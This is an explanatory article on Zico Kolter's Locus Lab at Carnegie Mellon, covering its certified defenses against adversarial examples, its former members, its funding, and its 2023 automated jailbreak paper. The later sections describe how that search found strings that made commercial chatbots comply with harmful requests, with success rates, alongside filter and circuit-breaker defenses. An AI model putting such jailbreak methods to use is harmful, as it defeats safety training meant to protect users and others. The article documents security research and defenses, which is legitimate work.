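# Zico Kolter's Locus Lab: influence and criticisms of its robustness research

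## The lab, its research and its former members

Locus Lab is the machine learning research group of Zico Kolter, a professor of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. It is known in AI safety for two lines of work on how AI systems fail under deliberate attack. The first, from 2017, produced image classifiers with a mathematical guarantee against small changes to their inputs. The second, which newspapers covered in 2023, produced automated attacks on chatbots' safeguards. Kolter now heads the university's Machine Learning Department. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Zico Kolter*, he also chairs the safety and security committee of OpenAI's board and advises Gray Swan, an AI security company he co-founded. Because he holds these posts, it matters how much the group's research changed, and how much of its standing comes from the university, the timing or other people's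 work.

According to Carnegie Mellon University's profile *Zico Kolter*, Kolter received his doctorate from Stanford in 2010 and spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher at MIT before coming to Pittsburgh in 2012. "Locus" stands for "Learning, Optimization, and Control, for Uncertain Systems". By 2019, when LocusLab published *Welcome to our new blog*, the name mattered mostly as the label of the GitHub repository where the group releases its code.

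The lab worked on other subjects before robustness. An older Carnegie Mellon University profile, *Zico Kolter*, lists sustainable energy first, followed by general problems in machine learning, optimization and control. The optimization work led to a new kind of neural network component, the optimization layer. An ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by weights and applies a simple function. An optimization layer treats its inputs as the terms of an optimization problem (a quantity to minimize and constraints to satisfy) and outputs the solution. Training such a network requires knowing how the solution changes when the problem changes slightly, which can be worked out from the conditions that define an optimum. In *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers*, Amos, Agrawal and colleagues built the technique into standard software, so that users can write down a convex problem and use it as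 a layer in a network.

Deep equilibrium models, which Shaojie Bai, Kolter and Vladlen Koltun introduced in 2019, apply a related idea to depth. The network solves for a state z that satisfies z = f(z, x), the point at which one more pass through the same layer would change nothing, instead of sending the input x through a long stack of different layers. LocusLab's *Group Blog* gives a rough sense of the lab's mix of topics. It has four research posts from 2019 and 2020, of which two concern robustness, one concerns optimization layers, and one concerns generalization, the question of why networks that fit their training data also do well on new data.

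### Adversarial examples and two kinds of defense

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The best-known one comes from Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy at Google. They started with a photograph that a network labeled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. For every pixel value, they computed whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error, then moved it in that direction by a fixed amount, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The changed picture looks the same to a person, but the network labeled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

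In general, an attacker of a classifier f looks for a change δ to an image x that makes f(x + δ) wrong while keeping the size of δ within a limit ε. Two measures of size are common. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, which the panda attack kept small. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes), so it permits a larger change to a few pixels if the others barely change. Neither matches human perception very well. For example, shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is almost invisible but can count as a large change under both.

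Adversarial training is the obvious response: attack the model during training and teach it the right answers on the attacked inputs. Written out, one chooses the network's weights θ to solve

minimize over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

where y is the correct label. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the defender's. In practice the defender takes a batch of images, runs some attack on each, updates the weights on the results, and repeats. The weak point is the inner step. For a deep network nobody can compute that maximum exactly at reasonable cost, so the defender trains against the worst change that a particular attack happened to find, and a worse one may exist.

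A defense that has survived the known attacks may still fail against a new one, whereas a proof covers every attack within its stated limit. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 test images correctly. If the best available attack breaks 400 of them, at most 600 are robust, and a better attack could lower that figure. If a certification method proves that no change within ε can alter the answer on 300 of them, at least 300 are robust, and no future attack within that limit can lower that minimum. The true number is between 300 and 600.

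Around 2018 this distinction began to matter in practice. In *Provable, structured, and efficient methods for robustness of deep networks*, a doctoral thesis from the lab, Wong (2020) describes the period as the field's first crisis. Researchers had proposed many heuristic defenses, others broke them, and the attackers won nearly every round of the resulting arms race. Proofs offered a way out, but training a network to be provable constrains it so heavily that it takes a lot of computation and greatly reduces ordinary accuracy. Adversarial training takes less computation, scales to larger networks and does better against actual attacks, and it has held up while other heuristic defenses were broken. Wong considers neither approach strictly better and says the choice depends on the application.

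The lab worked on both, and some of its findings about adversarial training were unflattering to the field. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that when such training runs too long, the network keeps improving on attacked training images but gets worse on attacked images it has not seen. They tried several standard remedies, including regularization (penalties that keep a model simple) and data augmentation, but none on its own did significantly better than stopping the training early. Wong concluded that early stopping alone could match virtually all the recent algorithmic improvements in adversarial training. A good part of the reported progress may therefore have come from when researchers stopped training.

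### Early funding

Military and civilian federal agencies paid for much of this work. Wong credits funding for the thesis research to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, the Office of Naval Research, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation, along with a private fellowship and a contract from Bosch, the German engineering company.

While he ran the lab, Kolter was also chief scientist of AI research at the Bosch Center for AI, in its Pittsburgh office. In his biography for L4DC, a conference on learning and control, titled *Zico Kolter*, he wrote that the center funded much of his group's research. Bosch got practical work in return. In 2019 and 2020, Wong worked there on a "virtual sensor" for truck engines, a neural network for the fuel injection system. He formally verified the network's worst-case error under pessimistic assumptions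 about noise in the physical sensors.

Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder, also recommended $330,000 over three years for Kolter's research on adversarial robustness, under its program on potential risks from advanced AI. That is $110,000 a year, which cannot have funded a group of more than a dozen members, and Open Philanthropy is not among the sponsors listed in Wong's thesis. The grant shows that a safety funder took robustness seriously as a safety problem, but it is not enough to credit safety philanthropy with the early certified defenses.

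### Where former members went

A lab can shape a field through the people it trains. Six former students and postdocs can be clearly traced from the lab to a recent post. Two still work mainly on robustness or verification, two use it as a secondary part of their work, and two became known for work in other areas.

Eric Wong is the clearest case of continuity. After the doctorate in 2020 came two years at MIT with Aleksander Mądry and then, from 2022, an assistant professorship at the University of Pennsylvania. The publications in Wong's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) run from certified image classifiers to jailbreaks, inputs that get a language model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. They include PAIR, a method by which one language model can jailbreak another, as well as a defense called SmoothLLM and a shared benchmark. Proofs remain part of the program: in 2025 the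 National Science Foundation awarded Wong $675,000 for work on explanations of AI decisions that come with certificates. (CVs need some care as evidence. In this one Wong claims to have "created the first provable defenses", whereas the thesis has the more modest "one of the earliest approaches", first only in scaling past small two-layer networks. The thesis wording is the safer one.)

Huan Zhang also continued to work on robustness. He was a postdoc at Carnegie Mellon from January 2021 to July 2023 and has since been an assistant professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, according to the university's page *Huan Zhang*. His team develops α,β-CROWN, a program for proving that a trained network behaves as specified on every input in a given region. It won the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition every year from 2021 to 2025, according to Schmidt Sciences'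 page *Huan Zhang*.

It is unclear how much of that belongs to Locus Lab. Zhang took his doctorate under Cho-Jui Hsieh at UCLA, according to the biographical note *Huan Zhang*, and the two had already published CROWN, the method that gave the verifier its name, in 2018. The award at the 2021 verification competition, VNN-COMP, went to nine people at four universities, including Hsieh. Only Zhang and Kolter were at Carnegie Mellon. Zhang therefore brought at least as much of a research program to the lab as he took from it. He and Kolter continued to collaborate, publishing joint papers in 2023 and 2024.

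Priya Donti, whom Kolter advised together with Inês Azevedo, joined MIT as an assistant professor in September 2023, according to MIT EECS's *Priya Donti named AI2050 Early Career Fellow*. She studies forecasting, optimization and control for power grids with a lot of renewable energy. Two papers from 2021 and 2022 listed in Donti's *Publications*, both with Kolter, apply adversarial training methods to scheduling power generation. In the 2021 paper, simultaneous equipment failures replace the attacker, and the operator looks for a schedule that still works under the worst of them. The problem has the same min-max structure as the formula above but involves no image classifier.

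Brandon Amos wrote *Differentiable Optimization-Based Modeling for Machine Learning* (2019) as a doctoral thesis under Kolter, then spent six years as a research scientist at Meta. Amos's homepage lists a post at the AI company Reflection AI from 2025. Most of the publications in Amos's CV (2025) concern optimization, generative models and reinforcement learning. Two papers from 2025 are about jailbreaking language models, but Amos wrote them years after leaving the lab, with colleagues from elsewhere.

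Jeremy Cohen is the most notable of the former members who left robustness research. As a student he was first author of the lab's 2019 paper on randomized smoothing, which certifies a classifier by taking its majority vote over many noisy copies of an input. It remains one of the group's best-known robustness results. He then began studying how optimization algorithms behave while they train a network. He finished his doctorate under Kolter and Ameet Talwalkar in 2024, according to ELLIIT's *Focus Period Lund 2026*, and joined the Flatiron Institute in New York that August. The Simons Foundation's *Jeremy Cohen* lists optimization in deep learning as his current work.

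Vaishnavh Nagarajan, a research scientist at Google, built his reputation on the study of generalization. With Kolter as his adviser, he argued in a paper that a standard family of theoretical guarantees may be unable to explain why deep networks generalize. The paper, which is not about attacks, is one of the lab's most honored. It won an award for new directions in 2019 at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Nagarajan now studies the limits of training models to predict the next word.

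Andy Zou and Alex Robey are often mentioned with the lab's former members but do not belong on a list of alumni. Zou, lead author of the 2023 jailbreak paper and chief technology officer of Gray Swan, was still a doctoral student under Kolter and Matt Fredrikson in April 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Andy Zou*. Robey is a postdoc with Kolter, according to Robey's homepage. The current positions of Leslie Rice, co-first author with Wong of the overfitting paper, and Mingjie Sun, another member from those years, are unconfirmed.

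### What the placements can show

Former members' professorships at Penn, Illinois and MIT are weaker evidence of the lab's influence than they appear. The reasons are inferred from the members' biographies, and no named critic seems to have raised them against the lab.

The six are a small and favorable sample. In the acknowledgments of the 2020 thesis, Wong thanks seventeen current and past members of the lab by name, and only four of them are among the six. The sample is favorable because people with academic or industrial research careers maintain public homepages, while someone who left research may leave no public record.

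Selection may also explain some of the former members' success. Carnegie Mellon says its Machine Learning Department, founded in 2006, was the first academic department of its kind in the world, and the university's School of Computer Science can choose among exceptional applicants. Nagarajan had ranked second at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras before joining the lab, and Zou had already trained at Berkeley with Dawn Song and Jacob Steinhardt. Students like these would probably have done well in many groups. Comparing them with similar students of other advisers at Carnegie Mellon would help separate what the lab added from what its members brought.

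Credit is also hard to divide. Cohen, Donti and Zou each had a second adviser, and Zhang had Hsieh as an adviser. Wong went on to work with Mądry, who had sat on his thesis committee and whose group had helped make adversarial training the standard empirical defense. Robey wrote jailbreak papers with Wong while earning his doctorate at Penn, then went to work for Kolter, Wong's former adviser. Wong's Penn papers and Robey's Carnegie Mellon papers are therefore not separate signs of the lab's reach, because they come from the same small community.

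Wong's history is the best evidence on the other side. According to the thesis, Wong came to Kolter as an undergraduate who "knew virtually nothing about machine learning but thought wind turbines were cool", and stayed for more than seven years. Selection by a graduate admissions committee explains little of that, and the later work on certificates continues what the two began together. Donti's grid papers are good evidence of a different sort, because they use the lab's technique. In both cases the content of the research shows the connection, and the job titles add little. But Kolter trained both of them, so use of the lab's methods by researchers with no ties to it would be a harder test.

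## Certified defenses: what they guarantee and how far they scaled

Certified defenses provide that harder test, because outside researchers have built on the lab's methods and shown where they stop working. The lab is known for two such defenses. The first, from 2017, trains a network together with a proof about its behavior. The second, randomized smoothing, which the lab refined in 2019, treats the network as a black box.

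### Training against a provable worst case

*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) studies networks built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. An attacker may change every pixel value by up to ε. The final scores the network can produce under these changes form a set, and the image is safe if the correct class has the highest score everywhere in that set. The set has an irregular, dented shape, and searching it exactly takes too long except for small networks. Wong and Kolter enclosed it in a larger convex set (one without dents), which is much easier to search.

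They built the enclosure by relaxing each unit. If a unit's possible inputs are all positive or all negative, its graph over that range is a straight line and needs no approximation. If the range spans zero, the graph has a kink, and the relaxation allows any output in the triangle between the kinked graph and a straight line joining its ends. For a unit whose input runs from −1 to 3, an input of 0 gives an output of 0, but the triangle allows anything up to 0.75. The extra outputs allowed at each unit add up from layer to layer, so the enclosure contains combinations of scores that no permitted image could produce.

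The proof for one image then goes as follows:

1. Work through the network layer by layer, computing ℓ and u for each unit from the bounds on the layers before it.
2. For each rival class, find the point in the enclosure where the correct class has the smallest lead over it. This is a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem.
3. If the smallest lead is positive for every rival, no permitted change can alter the answer. If it is negative for some rival, the question stays open, because the bad point may lie outside the true set.

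Solving a linear program for every image and every rival would be far too slow. But any valid solution to a linear program's companion problem, called its dual, gives a lower limit on the smallest lead, even if the solution isn't optimal. Wong and Kolter showed that one backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network produces such a solution, which made it possible to train on the bound. For each image, they replaced the usual loss with an upper bound on the loss anywhere in the permitted region, and adjusted the weights to reduce it. Adversarial training addresses the same min-max problem, but its attacks underestimate the inner maximum, while this bound overestimates it.

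On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they set the limit ε to 0.1, a tenth of the range from black to white. The resulting network misclassified 1.80% of unaltered test images, and no attack within the limit could push its error above 5.82%. A strong attack reached 4.11%, so the true worst-case error lies between 4.11% and 5.82%. A network trained in the usual way made fewer mistakes on unaltered digits (1.07%), but the same attack raised its error to 81.68%. The bound for that network was 100%, so the method could not guarantee any robustness for it.

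Training the MNIST network took about five hours on one graphics card, between a hundred and a thousand times as long as ordinary training. Wong and Kolter called the computation "completely infeasible" for ImageNet, the large photograph collection that was then the standard test of image classifiers.

In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018), Wong, Metzen and colleagues reduced the computation required. In the original method, it could grow with the square of the number of units. They estimated the most computationally demanding terms from a small number of random combinations, so computation during training grew only in proportion to network size. They also chained several networks into a cascade, in which each network handles the images that the earlier ones could not certify. The MNIST bound fell to 3.1%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, the bound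 fell from 80% to 36.4% when the attacker could move each pixel value by 2 of 255 levels.

At 8 levels, the limit usual in tests of adversarial training, the best bound on error was about 71%. The same cascade misclassified 70.8% of unaltered images, so nearly all of that error occurred without any attack. Wong and colleagues write in a footnote that they "fully realize the irony" of putting scaling in the title of a paper that stops at CIFAR-10. Their networks were still more than ten times larger than any that others had certified.

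### Certifying a vote over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided reasoning about the inside of the network. Take any classifier f and an image x. Add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, record the label that f gives, repeat many times, and return the most common label. This voting procedure is a new classifier, g, and the certificate applies to g and not to f. Let pA be the probability that f gives the winning label on a noisy copy, and pB the probability that it gives the runner-up. Then no change to x with an L2 length below

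R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the answer of g. Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, which turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations. Suppose σ = 0.5 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, with pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The proof finds the classifier that is easiest to attack among all those with the same vote shares as f. In the example, f gives the winning label on 90% of the noise cloud around x. The easiest such classifier to attack has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change, 1.28 standard deviations from x. The winning label keeps its majority until the attacker has moved the center of the cloud to that boundary, a distance of 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64. For any other classifier with the same vote shares,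 the attacker must move the center at least as far. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the formula is tight, meaning that nobody can certify a larger radius from pA and pB alone.

The method cannot compute pA exactly for a neural network, so it estimates it by sampling. The experiments used 100 noisy copies of each input to guess the most likely class and another 100,000 to put a lower bound on pA, then set pB to one minus that bound. The certificate is therefore statistical, with at most a 0.1% chance that the procedure returns too large a radius.

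On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier g classified 67% of unaltered test images correctly, and 49% correctly with a certified L2 radius of 0.5. Within that radius, an attacker can change one pixel value by 127 on the 0–255 scale, or 1,000 values by about 4 each.

Most of the lost accuracy comes from f having to recognize noisy images. In 2020, former and current lab members tried putting a denoiser in front of the classifier. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022), with Kolter as one of six authors, used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by learning to remove noise, so a ready-made one could clean up each noisy copy before a ready-made classifier labeled it. With 10,000 copies per image, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose to 71.1%, and accuracy on unaltered images rose to 82.8%.

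Certified accuracy on ImageNet in percent, with accuracy on unaltered images in parentheses:

| L2 radius | Cohen and colleagues | Best other method before 2022's diffusion approach | Carlini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 (67) | 57.0 (68.0) | 71.1 (82.8) |
| 1.0 | 37 (57) | 44.6 (57.0) | 54.3 (77.1) |
| 2.0 | 19 (57) | 30.4 (49.8) | 29.5 (60.0) |
| 3.0 | 12 (44) | 23.4 (49.8) | 13.1 (60.0) |

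The middle column is good evidence of influence, because the comparison behind it lists seven refinements of smoothing published between 2019 and 2022, none co-authored by Kolter. The last column is harder to credit to the lab. Carlini and colleagues wrote that their approach "requires no new technical ideas", and much of the gain came from large image models that other groups had trained for other purposes. Extra training data may also have helped. They checked this on CIFAR-10, where a classifier trained only on that dataset certified 55.7% at radius 0.5, against 63.0% for one with broader training, but a little extra training on denoised images closed the gap.

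### Were these the first methods?

OpenAI (2024) credited Kolter with "developing the first methods for creating deep learning models with guaranteed robustness" when he joined its board in August 2024. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon’s Kolter Joins OpenAI Board of Directors, Safety and Security Committee* has nearly the same wording. No named critic seems to have disputed the claim, but the dates of the papers support only a narrower one.

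*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, by Hein and Andriushchenko, came out in May 2017, six months before Wong and Kolter's paper. Hein and Andriushchenko bounded how fast the gap between two class scores can shrink near an input, which gives a minimum size for any change to the input that alters the classifier's answer. They added a training penalty to enlarge that minimum, and also described their guarantees as the first. For neural networks, though, they worked out the bound only for a single hidden layer. Wong and Kolter acknowledged the work and made a finer distinction, saying that it trained on a stand-in for the bound rather than the bound itself.

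Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, trained on their bound, again for one hidden layer. They claimed to be the first to do so, "along with the concurrent work" from Carnegie Mellon. Their bound on MNIST error was 35% at the same ε of 0.1, against Wong and Kolter's 5.8%. Much of that difference probably came from the size and type of network, since on the small networks that the Stanford group used, Wong and Kolter got a better bound but a worse ordinary error.

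If "deep" means more than one hidden layer, Wong and Kolter have a strong claim to the first method that trained deep networks on a provable bound against small pixel changes. In the broader field of guaranteed robustness for neural networks, they were among the first, but others came earlier.

The lab was not the first to certify classifiers by smoothing, which involves adding random noise. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues had done so on ImageNet a year before the lab's paper, in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018). They borrowed from differential privacy, which randomizes a computation on a database so that changing one record barely affects the output, and treated pixels as the records. *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (2018) then improved the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues credited both papers in the lab's own, which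 added the exact radius and much better results. At radius 0.5 on ImageNet, their method certified 49% of images, compared with 16% for the 2018 method. Given how quickly the guarantees were improving, someone else might well have found the tight formula soon afterward.

### Why certification has been hard to scale

The triangle relaxation in the 2017 method is one obstacle. In *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) observed that such relaxations are loose on networks that weren't trained for them, and proposed a tighter, more elaborate one. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed more generally that Wong and Kolter's method and many of its competitors belong to a family that relaxes a network one layer at a time, and that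 the whole family shares a limit on how tight its bounds can be.

They spent more than 22 years of processor time computing that limit on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, and it barely improved on Wong and Kolter's bound. The smallest successful attacks they found were still 1.5 to 5 times larger than the changes they could certify, so better engineering within the family could not close the gap. Huan Zhang, who later joined the lab, was a co-author. In reply, *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) introduced a tighter relaxation of single neurons that gets past the limit, and a fast verifier based on it beat the best that the older family could achieve. Smoothing was never subject to the limit, because it does not relax the network.

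Certified defenses lowered ordinary accuracy in the lab's own results. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, Wong and Kolter's training raised the error on unaltered images from 9.36% to 21.73%. Wong and colleagues found that the robustness penalty was often so strong that many of the network's weights shrank to zero, leaving much of its capacity unused. Smoothing causes a milder loss, which grows with the radius because larger radii need more noise. The 2022 method worked well at small radii, with the smoothed classifier scoring 82.8% on ImageNet, compared with 88.6% for the classifier alone. The method performed poorly at large radii, where the heavy noise tends to make the diffusion model invent details, sometimes from the wrong class. At radius 3, it did worse than classifiers trained specially for smoothing.

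Sampling has to be repeated for every certificate. The 100,000 noisy copies took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds per ImageNet image. They pointed out that a prediction without a certificate is much faster, since 100 copies took 0.15 seconds and gave 65% accuracy. But with so few copies the classifier abstained 12% of the time, and an attacker could make it abstain more often. Certifying a large radius also takes many copies, because even when all 100,000 agree, the method can certify a radius of only about 4σ.

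The most basic limit is dimension, d, the number of pixel values. An L2 radius of R guarantees an L-infinity radius of only R/√d. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved that replacing smoothing's Gaussian noise with any other noise drawn independently for each value does not improve this dependence on d.

If an attacker adds the same amount t to each of d values, their sum shifts by d × t, while independent noise with standard deviation σ makes the sum vary by only about σ√d. The attack can therefore change the output of a classifier that relies on the sum once t reaches roughly σ/√d. A certificate based only on vote shares has to hold for that classifier too, so it cannot guarantee robustness to much larger changes. Kumar and colleagues noted that Blum and colleagues had independently found the same difficulty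 in 2020.

These guarantees are small when every pixel value can change. An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels in three colors has 150,528 values, and the square root of that is about 388. An L2 radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees an L-infinity radius of 0.5/388, or 0.0013. That is about a third of 1/255, the smallest change a standard image file can store. The panda attack changed every value by about 1/255. On an image of this size, that gives an L2 length of about 1.5, three times the radius used for the headline figures. At radius 1.5, Carlini and colleagues certified 38.1% of images.

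Cohen and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that a picture with more pixels can tolerate more noise before its content disappears, so σ can grow with resolution. The argument holds up because averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 picture gives a 56 × 56 picture with a quarter of the noise, and √d also grows by a factor of four between the two sizes. So in principle, higher resolution need not shrink the L-infinity guarantee, but it doesn't enlarge it either, and the guarantee was already tiny. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) instead smooths in lower-dimensional spaces, but its guarantee is still in L2, so converting it to L-infinity means dividing by the same √d.

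### Small changes and real attackers

The lab itself raised the objection that a proof about small pixel changes is of limited use if attackers make other kinds of changes. Wong and Kolter pointed to researchers who had fooled face recognition with specially made glasses, and to others who had fooled image classifiers by rotating or shifting pictures. Neither attack stays within a small L-infinity limit. Six months later, Wong and colleagues called choosing which changes a network should resist one of the main challenges for the field.

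There are two reasonable replies to the objection that norm limits are unrealistic. The first is that someone who cannot solve the simple version of the problem is unlikely to solve the realistic one. Raghunathan and colleagues treated the norm limit as a stand-in for "imperceptible" and observed that nobody knew how to build accurate classifiers that were robust even to attacks within it. The second is that certification can cover other kinds of attack. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) generalizes smoothing beyond Gaussian noise and pixels, and applies it to attackers who corrupt the labels in the training data. But each extension needs a precise description of what the attacker may do, which is easy to write for flipped labels and much harder for everything a person might wear in front of a camera.

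### Certification in 2025 and 2026

Research on smoothing has continued, much of it along the lines of the 2022 paper. Denoised pictures differ slightly from the photographs a classifier was trained on, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that addressing this mismatch gives the best certified accuracy yet for the diffusion approach. *Beyond Classification* (2025) applies diffusion denoising to DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, and includes tasks such as estimating depth from a picture. It tests resistance only to particular attacks, so its results are not certified. Work on the theory also continues, with *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* appearing in September 2026.

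None of these papers certifies a large language model, and the lab's methods are hard to apply to one. An L2 radius suits pixel values, which an attacker can alter by any small amount. A prompt is made of separate words, and replacing one can reverse the prompt's meaning. An attacker can also write a new prompt, which a small radius around the old one would not cover. The lab began working on language models in 2023 by developing attacks on them.

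## The 2023 jailbreak paper and the research that followed

The lab's best-known work on language models is an attack. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) showed that an automated search could find jailbreaks, strings of text that got a chatbot to comply with a harmful request when added to it. The researchers ran the search on small open models, whose inner workings anyone can inspect, but the same strings also worked on commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT. In a talk that December, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Kolter (2023) said he had thought he was "finally out" of research on attacks.

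The main test used 388 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage that each chatbot complied with. The last column counts a request if at least one of four strings got the chatbot to comply.

| Chatbot | Request alone | Any of four strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 46.9 |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0 | 66.0 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 2.1 |

Elsewhere the paper gives 53.6% for GPT-4. The differences between chatbots are hard to interpret. One of the open models, Vicuna, was trained on ChatGPT's answers, and Zou and colleagues suspected that this helped the strings transfer to OpenAI's models. Claude 2's low figure may be partly due to a separate filter that seemed to screen prompts before they reached the model. PaLM-2 gave eight answers to each prompt, any of which could count as a success.

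### What the paper added

In *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, an undated page on Gray Swan's website, Zou, Wang and colleagues make the largest claim for the work, calling it the "first-ever automated jailbreaking method" for large language models. The 2023 paper claimed only the first reliable transfer of automatically generated, universal jailbreaks to a wide range of models. A universal jailbreak is a single string that works for many different requests. The paper's account of earlier research supports the narrower claim.

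In 2019, Wallace and colleagues found universal triggers, and some that they found on a small version of GPT-2 also worked on a larger one. In 2023, Jones and colleagues reported that about half of a set of prompts that made GPT-2 produce toxic text did the same with a later OpenAI model. But none of those models had a chatbot's safety training. Users had been bypassing that training by hand for months, and a few weeks before the lab's paper, Wei and colleagues' *Jailbroken* examined why such jailbreaks work.

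Nobody had reliably automated the process against a chatbot trained to refuse. Carlini, Nasr and others tried in June 2023 and reported that existing search methods were not good enough for text. Carlini and Nasr also co-authored the lab's paper, although Carnegie Mellon University's announcement, *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, names only Fredrikson, Kolter, Zou and Wang.

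The new search was a modest change to a 2020 method called AutoPrompt. Zou and colleagues wrote that the parts of their method had "existed in very similar forms in the literature" and credited the results to the combination. They also compared the two searches within the same setup, using each to look for a single string that would work on 100 new requests. On Vicuna, both succeeded 98% of the time. The new search helped mostly on Llama 2, a chatbot from Meta that was harder to break, where it reached 84% and AutoPrompt 35%. Since the change was so small, another group would probably have found it soon.

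### Reception

Metz (2023) covered the paper for the *New York Times* on the day it came out. Somesh Jha, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who also worked at Google, called it "a game changer" that could force the industry to rethink how it built safeguards. Gray Swan's page lists more than 400 citations in under a year, but that count doesn't separate researchers who built on the method from those who cited it in passing.

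Its use as a standard test is better evidence, although the people who made the attack a common baseline were often close to the lab. HarmBench, a 2024 collection of harmful requests and attacks for comparing defenses, includes the lab's method, but Zou and Wang co-wrote the benchmark. Wong and Robey co-wrote JailbreakBench, another shared benchmark from that year.

### Publishing a working attack

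Publishing the method and code made them available to anyone who wanted to misuse them. The authors' main answer is that they warned the companies first. According to the paper, they shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Metz reported that they told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI "earlier in the week". Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software commonly give the vendor about 90 days to fix it, and a few days is not enough to retrain a chatbot. On release day, Willison (2023), a programmer who blogs about language models, tried one of the published strings on ChatGPT, and it worked.

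More notice might not have helped much, though. A company can block a particular string, but Kolter told Metz that one could make "as many of these attacks as you want" in a short time. As another precaution, the researchers held back some of their strings, according to Metz, but the code was public, so anyone with the right hardware could generate new ones.

On the paper's website, Zou and colleagues also argued that the techniques were simple, had appeared in similar forms before, and were within reach of any dedicated team. Handwritten jailbreaks were already circulating, so they judged the added harm to be small for the time being. This argument is reasonable, but it is in tension with Gray Swan's claim to a "first-ever" method, because the lab deserves less credit for finding the attack first if others could have found it easily. The criticism about timing is an inference from the dates.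 Neither Jha nor Aviv Ovadya of Harvard, the two outside researchers Metz quoted, objected to publication. Ovadya said the work showed the "brittleness of the defenses".

### Filtering the strings

Most of the attack strings look like nonsense, which makes them easy to catch. A perplexity filter uses a language model to measure how improbable a text is, and a string of word fragments and stray punctuation is far less probable than an ordinary question. The group replied in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) that such filters stop only attackers who don't adapt to them. The 2023 paper had already pointed out that detectors for adversarial images failed once attackers targeted the detector along with the classifier.

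The reply is a stronger defense of the general point than of the original strings. An attacker who needs readable text can write it by hand, and human attackers have proved very good at this. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Position* that manual attacks still beat automated ones at finding the worst inputs. Carlini co-authored both that paper and the 2023 one.

The method has lasted longer as a laboratory test. In the 2024 experiments it succeeded 44.5% of the time against Llama 3, a newer Meta model, more than any other attack that worked through the prompt alone. Those experiments also included a version of Mistral, another open model, that HarmBench had trained to resist the lab's attack. The attack succeeded against it only 7.8% of the time, but the training did not give general protection, since PAIR, the method from Wong's group, still succeeded 59.9% of the time.

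### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers were the group's own attempt at a defense that would not depend on knowing the attack. The paper came out of Gray Swan, with Kolter as an adviser. Its premise is that many different prompts can lead a model to a harmful answer, but the model's internal state while it writes that answer should look much the same each time. The defense therefore retrains the model to disrupt that state. Let h₀ be the original model's internal state on a piece of text, and h the retrained model's state on the same text. Training minimizes

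a × max(0, cos(h₀, h)) on harmful text + b × ‖h₀ − h‖ on ordinary text

The cosine is 1 when the two states point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore turns the state on harmful text away from the direction it had when the model produced the harmful answer, and the model stops or produces gibberish. The second term keeps the state on ordinary text where it was. During training, a falls by half while b rises from zero to the same value.

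Across ten tests on HarmBench requests, the average rate of harmful compliance fell from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama 3, and from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral. Scores on a standard test of conversation barely changed. Zou and colleagues described the method as "attack-agnostic" and said it held up even against attackers with access to the model's internals.

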